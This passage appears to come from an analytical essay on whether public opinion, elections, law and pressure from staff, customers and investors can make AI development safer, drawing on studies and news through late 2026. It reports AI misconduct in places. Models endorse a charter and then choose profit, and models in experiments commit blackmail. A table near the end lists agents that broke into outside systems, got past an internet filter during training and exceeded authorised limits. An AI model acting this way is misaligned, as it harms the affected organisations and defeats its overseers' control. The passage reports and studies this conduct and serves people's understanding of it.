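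Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the model for the cause and found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona", a kind of stock villain. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

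So models do seem to have learned the villain character from the public's stories. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the stories themselves, this did not reliably make them misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. It took a developer's training examples to make the models act like the villain.

Developers can also reverse the damage with little data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 200 good examples suppressed the misalignment caused by the insecure code. By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that extra pretraining documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. A small quantity of text can also have a large effect during pretraining, so the number of people who express a value doesn't determine whether the finished model adopts it.

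### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A long-standing philosophical objection is that a model could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. A con man may understand exactly what his victims care about and use that knowledge to rob them. Rob Bensinger made the point about AI in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Nick Bostrom had argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a machine could get better at understanding people without becoming kinder to them. Pretraining illustrates the difference between understanding values and holding them, because a model that predicts human text well has to predict the writing of swindlers as well as honest people.

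Predicting which acts people will call wrong is different from judging that those acts are wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. Even if that is impossible, a machine that can predict people's moral judgments doesn't necessarily make such judgments itself, so it may have no motivation to act on them.

The best reply is that a language model starts with no goal, whereas the objection assumes a system that already has one and learns about people as a means of achieving it. A language model's knowledge and conduct both come from training on text, so knowledge of human values could become part of what guides its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to commit blackmail less often.

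They also found that examples of good conduct worked better when they included the reasons for it. Training a model on transcripts in which an AI avoided the misdeed reduced its misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well. The AI never faced the dilemma itself in those conversations, so the model must have learned something more general than to refuse in similar situations.

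The results from the shipping experiment count against the reply. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before, but it mostly chose profit. It also began to follow the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. In a variant with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the profitable crew. Even Claude's answers differed depending on whether Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

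Whether or not a machine can care about anything, safety depends on it acting on a value even when that means giving something up, and in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Baines and colleagues tested the second of these by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the job examples. Their largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on text about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The text made a real difference, but nobody should rely on a safety rule that a model follows about half the time. Developers have to test a model's behaviour, which is part of technical control, rather than ask the model what it values, because the answers hardly changed when the behaviour did.

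### Asking the public what a model should do

If developers have most of the influence, they could use it on the public's behalf by asking people what they want and training a model accordingly. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for gathering the opinions of large groups. Anthropic then used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to judge and revise its answers according to a list of written principles.

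The public's statements needed a good deal of work before they could serve as that list. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), four people selected statements by the votes they had received, grouped them and rewrote them as principles. The model trained on the result showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, on all nine dimensions measured, and did equally well on ordinary tasks. Public input did change the model, but *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, points out that nobody had yet examined how far a model follows individual principles in its list.

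The votes also amounted to a kind of majority rule, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes, because the principles that most participants chose govern everyone. This problem is often hard to see in surveys of public opinion. The organisers had also screened participants to avoid off-topic statements, so Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation, questioned how representative the participants were. The website also reports that the model Anthropic trained on 75 principles remained an experiment that the public could not use.

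OpenAI ran a larger exercise about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which have little to do with whether a powerful system would resist being shut down.

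OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and sent them through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also said that the more authority a rule had, the less likely it would be to accept a change to it. The immediate result was a revised document, and revisions reach users only when the company trains a model to follow them.

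The public had gained no lasting role in writing AI constitutions by August 2026. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that employees still write most of these documents, with some outside consultation, and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish them as stand-alone documents. An edit to one can affect the training data, the scoring and the later tests, so a citizen who could change a single sentence might have more influence than one who wrote thousands of kind words on the web.

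A majority could try to force such a change by law. McMullan and Frazier argue that in the United States, constitutional free speech protections would probably prevent the government from dictating the parts of a company's documents that express its values. The government could still require companies to publish their documents, regulate what their systems do, or refuse to buy models that don't meet its standards. Without outside pressure, the public depends on the company's continued goodwill. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, warns that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. Its example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after two years of insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI.

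People's values can therefore reach AI systems through training data, but this still depends on engineers, contrary to Gawdat's hope. Even the stories about AI had a harmful influence only because developers had left them in the training text. The improvements came from people who designed documents, chose examples, trained models and tested the results. Those people can draw their goals from good public values, but they still need methods that work and an employer that lets them use those methods.

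## How far public opinion binds governments

The third premise of the political route is that people's action changes what governments do. The United States is a good place to test this, because several frontier developers are headquartered there and AI became an election issue there in 2026. Political scientists had already long studied how closely American policy follows American opinion.

### Whose wishes become policy

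The best-known study found that the average American has almost no influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page gathered 1,779 national poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th income percentile, using the latter to represent the economic elite. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side and whether the government made the change within four years.

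They scored the position of the interest groups with a formula:

net alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

A group that only somewhat favored or opposed a proposal counted half as much as one with a strong position. If five groups strongly oppose a proposal and none supports it, the score is −1.79. Adding one strong supporter raises the score to −1.10, a gain of 0.69, while adding an eleventh supporter to ten others raises it by only 0.09. Gilens and Page assumed these diminishing gains because they expected each extra ally to matter less; they did not find them in their data.

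The preferences of average citizens, the preferences of the affluent and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. In a model that included all three, the influence of average citizens fell to almost nothing. The chance of a policy change was about 30% whether few or most average citizens wanted it. It rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly against to strongly in favour. Even so, the three together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

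Critics dispute what these figures mean. Median-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), found that support in the two groups differed by no more than 10 points on 82% of the questions. Where the gap was wider, the two groups still tended to rank policies in a similar order. In his invented example, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. A government that followed either group alone would put schools first, which Enns calls coincidental representation. His example depends on governments taking up policies in order of popularity. If they instead adopted every policy with majority support, a government that followed the middle would raise the minimum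 wage and one that followed the affluent would not.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined how often the rich and the middle class got their way. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against limits on political spending, the two groups agree about 90% of the time, and the rich win 53% of the disagreements. In a set of about 1,800 questions, that would be about 180 disagreements, of which the rich won about 95, five more than an even split.

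These criticisms concern income and don't affect two findings that matter more for AI. First, interest groups did not represent the public, since their positions had almost no correlation with the average citizen's (0.04). Second, business groups had more combined influence than mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them joined each dispute. An individual business group had about as much influence as an individual mass-membership group.

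The status quo also limits the public's influence. When 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time, and narrow majorities got the change they wanted about 30% of the time. Slowing AI development would take a new law, so companies that want to carry on can do so if Congress does nothing. Coincidental representation could help the cautious majority a little, because well-paid professionals in the seven-country experiment also put safety first.

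### Quiet issues and loud ones

Public opinion seems to influence governments more when people are paying attention. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each American state. States were more likely to adopt more popular policies, but their laws matched the majority's view only about half the time. They matched more often on highly salient issues.

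In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters follow. Politicians there relied on managers for expertise and had little to gain by opposing them, so the managers usually got the rules they wanted. He argues that once voters care about an issue, a politician can win votes by defying business, and lobbying becomes less effective.

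AI policy seems to have drawn little public attention until recently, since few people responded when governments asked about it. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, about one for every 50,000 people. The United States received 326, about one for every million people, and Colombia received 73. Colombia's consultation lasted little more than a week, and more than half of its respondents were academics. The American consultation, on AI models that anyone can download, included 52 sub-questions.

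Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments had informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none had been responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The verdict seems harsh on Australia, whose government published a summary of the comments and set up a temporary expert group in response. Also, a few hundred volunteers, many of them companies and academics, can't show a government what the public as a whole wants, so ignoring them isn't the same as defying a majority.

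### American AI law before the midterms

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill on frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to be able to shut them down and to hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. It is unclear whether he went against public opinion in California, because supporters and opponents of the bill each commissioned polls that favoured their own side.

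In 2025 the industry's allies in the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. The senators were also defending a power that states already had, which Gilens and Page's data suggest is much easier than winning something new.

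President Trump then tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do. He told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors of both parties objected. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

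States kept legislating. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and that New York and Illinois have copied the law. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty to hold back a dangerous model, which gave it a better chance of becoming law. In Colorado, legislators repealed and replaced the country's first comprehensive state AI law, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending.

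Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no safety bill in Congress had enough support to advance when AI leaders began to warn of disaster in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought concerns about human extinction were overstated and said that companies could police themselves, and Trump called the issue a hoax.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might still find a problem that a company had missed or hidden, but the company could ignore the auditor and release the model.

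### What the midterm elections decided

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reported that they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats as of 2 December, with three races undecided. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported 173 House seats for Republicans and a 56 to 44 Senate majority for Democrats, counting independents who caucus with them.

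AI mattered to many voters. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is higher than the 44% of registered voters who had told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, but that exit poll's question also covered data centres, and many respondents may have been thinking of those.

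The election result is weak evidence of a mandate on AI. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributed it to anger over high prices and the Iran war, and to concern about corruption. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reported that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. An opposition party with those advantages might have won nearly as many seats if nobody had mentioned AI. The party's plan for its first 100 days is mainly about the cost of living and oversight of the administration.

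Ballot measures are better evidence because people vote on a single question. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Either way, when people could vote directly on something about AI, they nearly always chose to restrict it, but their reasons may have had little to do with safety.

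Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, fought over AI regulation.

| Network | Aim | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |

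These figures, from NDTV Profit and Stan, seem to favour Leading the Future, but it spread much of its money over incumbents who would have won anyway. Its largest spending in a competitive general election race was well over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Even when the donors' side won a race, the winner didn't always support their cause. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Its greatest success came in June, when Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.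 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

Public First gives the cautious majority an organised group with money, which it usually lacks. In Gilens and Page's scheme, the first group on a side that had none makes the most difference. But the money comes partly from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, so the public's side depends on a frontier developer that wants regulation. If Anthropic and the public disagreed about how strict the rules should be, the public might lose much of its organised support.

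### What could stop a frontier model

By December 2026, American voters and legislators had placed several restrictions on the AI industry, but none of those in the table lets a government stop a frontier model. The bills that would do so were still in Congress.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Voters approved about 40 | None |
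| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | None; they require disclosure |
| White House accord | Signed | None; it is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, under revision | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
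| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act has had the best prospects because it began with support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a draft the two released in June. Under that draft, according to Broadband Breakfast, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would face an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing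 over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight.

Officials could suspend a model only once the risk was already imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants them to have the power to make companies fix known gaps earlier. Officials would still need tests that reveal the danger, so how well the law worked would depend on technical methods as well as political will.

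The bill would also have suspended, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and many Democrats objected to the suspension. Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But on 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

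Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Judging by Crowell & Moring's November survey, it had gone no further. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The ban's reach depends largely on whether a system must meet every criterion. If one were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already sell, because AI tools already speed up AI researchers' work, but if all were required, a company might argue that each new model fell just short.

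Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start over.

### Sixty votes and a veto

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because 41 senators can block a final vote. The Democrats have 56 seats, four short of that threshold, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out to reporters after the election. The rule helps his side, which opposes regulation and needs only 41 votes to block it.

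The president can then veto the bill, as McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, points out. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house:

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republican votes

House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republican votes

These figures assume that everyone votes and no Democrat defects. Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of the Republican senators and nearly a fifth of the Republicans in the House, fewer if they win the undecided seats. A majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule, but the veto is in the Constitution. A bill that Trump opposes therefore needs far more than majority support in Congress, even if most Americans want it. Democrats could get these votes, since roughly half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but Republican members of Congress would have to side with those voters against their president. Sanders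 thinks Trump may be persuadable, because he "changes his mind every day".

Legislators can sometimes get round a veto by attaching a measure to a bill that the president needs. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on sales of advanced chips to China to the annual defence bill. The Senate can also reach sixty votes on subjects that annoy voters across the country. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on permits and energy costs. The bill would require the federal energy regulator to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, but it would do nothing to make AI models safer.

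The same obstacles protect existing state laws. The industry wants one federal law that overrides them, which would also need 60 votes. WilmerHale thinks the new Congress is unlikely to pass one. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. A strict law in California alone could bind several frontier developers, because they are based there.

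### The European law and its delays

The European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act in 2024, when AI mattered little in elections. Officials and legislators did more to produce the law than any public campaign, so strong rules don't always depend on public pressure. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw a model from the EU market.

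A law passed without much public pressure can also be weakened with little public attention. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay parts of the act. The Commission proposed a delay that November, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The *National Law Review* reported that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of those duties, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, had been due in August 2026. The rules for the most powerful models kept their original dates. The delay therefore mainly affected protections that people might notice in their own lives, which suggests that few people were following changes to the act.

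### Blocked, or beginning to work

The American record supports two readings. The pessimistic one is that politicians have blocked what the public wants and will continue to. A majority has wanted AI to slow down since at least 2023, yet a governor vetoed the strongest state bill and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In Gilens and Page's data, most of the policy changes that happened within four years happened in the first two, so three years without a federal law is a bad sign.

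On a hopeful reading, public opinion binds governments once voters care enough about an issue. Until 2026 most people had an opinion about AI but few voted on it, and by Culpepper's argument business should win under those conditions. Once voters cared, the candidate the industry spent most on in the general election lost, a main donor held back his money, and politicians of both parties began to promise rules. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, will sit in the House from January. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

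The hopeful reading explains the timing better. It also explains why voters have had most success with data centres, which they can see, and least with the testing of frontier models, which they can't. But even if it is right, Trump will hold the veto until January 2029, and the laws most likely to pass before then are ones that large developers can accept. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both developers and safety advocates. A law that let officials stop a release over a developer's objections would be much stronger evidence that opinion binds governments.

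Such a law would still leave many decisions to be made out of public view. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials would license the organisations that check frontier models, and those organisations would judge whether a developer had done enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Those decisions will have the attention of every frontier developer but few voters.

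## Pressure on AI companies from staff, customers and investors

Even where no law binds it, an AI company depends on researchers who can leave, customers who can cancel and investors who can withhold money. If enough of them insisted on safety, the third premise could hold for companies even if governments did nothing.

### What staff have won and lost

Staff have leverage because few people know how to build frontier models and rival companies want to hire them. Google's employees used this leverage in 2018 against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 of them signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Managers resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

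Google's published AI principles had ruled out weapons, but the company removed that language in February 2025. In April 2026 it was negotiating to supply its models for classified military work. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Sundar Pichai to refuse, as reported in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google can't monitor how its models are used on a classified network, so the staff argued that trust would be the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

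Google signed the contract within about a day. The Decoder reported that it lets the Pentagon use the models for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The contract also contains clauses against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts said these clauses weren't binding.

The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the Maven petition, and there was almost no time to gather more. OpenAI had also signed a Pentagon deal two months earlier, so a refusal by Google wouldn't have kept the military from getting advanced AI. An internal ethics review had more effect than the letter. In February, Google had dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after the review, according to The Next Web.

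OpenAI's staff had more success against Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future. Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had promised the super PAC network $50 million. Employees saw the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. They warned that it was damaging the company's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). In June, Brockman told them in an internal message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more than the $25 million already paid, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

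The headline of Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) credits the staff, but Brockman may already have been hesitating. His second payment was due in the first quarter of 2026 and hadn't arrived by the end of it. In May he said in an interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Still, by objecting, employees could influence far more money than they gave themselves. When some of them pooled money for a rival super PAC in July, they raised a little over $200,000, less than 1% of what Brockman had withheld. However, their success affected his personal spending, not which models OpenAI builds.

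### A petition that the employers endorsed

In late July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems that do AI research. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224.

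In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi reproduces a count of signatories at three companies on the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are small, but they understate support among people with influence. LinkedIn's totals count every kind of employee, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement.

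That endorsement makes the petition hard to count as pressure on the companies. They could easily endorse it because it committed them to nothing, and the signatories addressed their demand to the US government. The signatories explained that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Many of the people best placed to restrain a frontier developer from inside therefore thought internal pressure would not be enough.

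The modest wording also attracted people who want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. Zvi defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. That seems right for a first step, but support for developing the tools doesn't show how many signatories would agree to use them.

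### Customers who complain and customers who leave

OpenAI has reversed product decisions quickly when users complained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes two cases from 2025. In the first, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that many called it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. In the second, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users had become attached to, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

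Customers don't always push a company towards caution. According to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in October 2025 to release a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality that people had liked in GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that some users in the campaign to keep GPT-4o also wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to its safety mechanisms and behavioural restrictions. They cared about how the product behaved towards them, and a company that gave them everything they asked for could have become less safe.

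The largest boycott with published figures was QuitGPT. Young left-leaning activists started it in late January 2026, partly because Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. About 17,000 people had signed up by mid-February, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

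The boycott grew much larger at the end of that month because of a dispute over military AI. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for guarantees that it wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports QuitGPT's claim that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott.

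Even if all of them had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. According to app data in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, but the number using it each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

ChatGPT then kept growing. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app's monthly users rose 62% in the year to June. That is a gain of about 380 million, or roughly a million a day, so less than three days of average growth would have replaced everyone QuitGPT counted.

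The loss of revenue would also have been small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* imagines that 10 million users leave and that 5% of them had been paying. At $20 a month each, the loss comes to:

500,000 × $20 × 12 = $120 million a year

OpenAI was aiming for revenue of about $30 billion in 2026, so it would have lost about 0.4% of that.

Bad publicity may have achieved more than the cancellations. After the backlash, Altman promised extra safeguards against government surveillance of US citizens, although TechSpot thought they left obvious loopholes. Anthropic's Claude also rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first place a month later, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes this as a sign that the company's principles may be good for business. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. An analyst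 at Sensor Tower, which collected the data, partly attributed the later growth of ChatGPT's rivals to better models.

Most importantly for the risk of a dangerous system, people who switch from ChatGPT to Claude still pay a frontier developer. Switching may reward the more careful company, but it doesn't reduce total spending on frontier AI. A boycott would do that only if people gave up chatbots altogether, and few who find them useful seem willing to.

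### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Directors and investors can put more direct pressure on a company, but in the best-known case they took opposite sides. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, appeared surprised. More than 730 employees then threatened to join a new research team at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He returned five days after his dismissal, according to Allwork.Space (2023).

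Many people saw the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as a failed attempt to slow AI development. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about advanced AI. But Helen Toner, one of those directors, wrote that the dispute was about the board's ability to supervise the company. She denied any "desire to slow down OpenAI's work", Fortune (2023) reported.

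The outcome still matters for any board that does want to stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff could have continued their work elsewhere with an investor's money. The threat to leave for a competitor also worried OpenAI's managers during the dispute over Brockman's donation. Employees can use this threat whatever their aims, to defeat a cautious board as easily as to restrain a reckless executive.

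### Promises and pauses

Companies also make promises that no law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it did so to avoid slowing development. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

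A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will build the most advanced systems. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and a pledge that lapses when a rival is close offers no protection in a tight race.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month, giving up government business over surveillance and weapons, but it would not promise to fall behind in capability. A company may find it easier to lose a contract for its principles than to give up its place in the race.

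Developers still paused some work later that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the pauses in August. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account of the September pause. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report about the shelved release.

| When | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | An incident: its agents had broken into another company's systems in July |
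| August 2026 | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Incidents: its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An incident: an agent had got past an internet filter during training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A failed test: the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

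The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to a different set of incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the pause followed a failure of technical control rather than a boycott or petition. Public opinion may still have mattered indirectly, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to fear how customers and legislators would react to a repeat. But the companies needed monitoring and tests to detect the problem before they could respond to it, so public commitment and technical control were complements here.

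Governments caused other delays that year, so those delays are not evidence that reputation restrains companies. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

### When a rival is close behind

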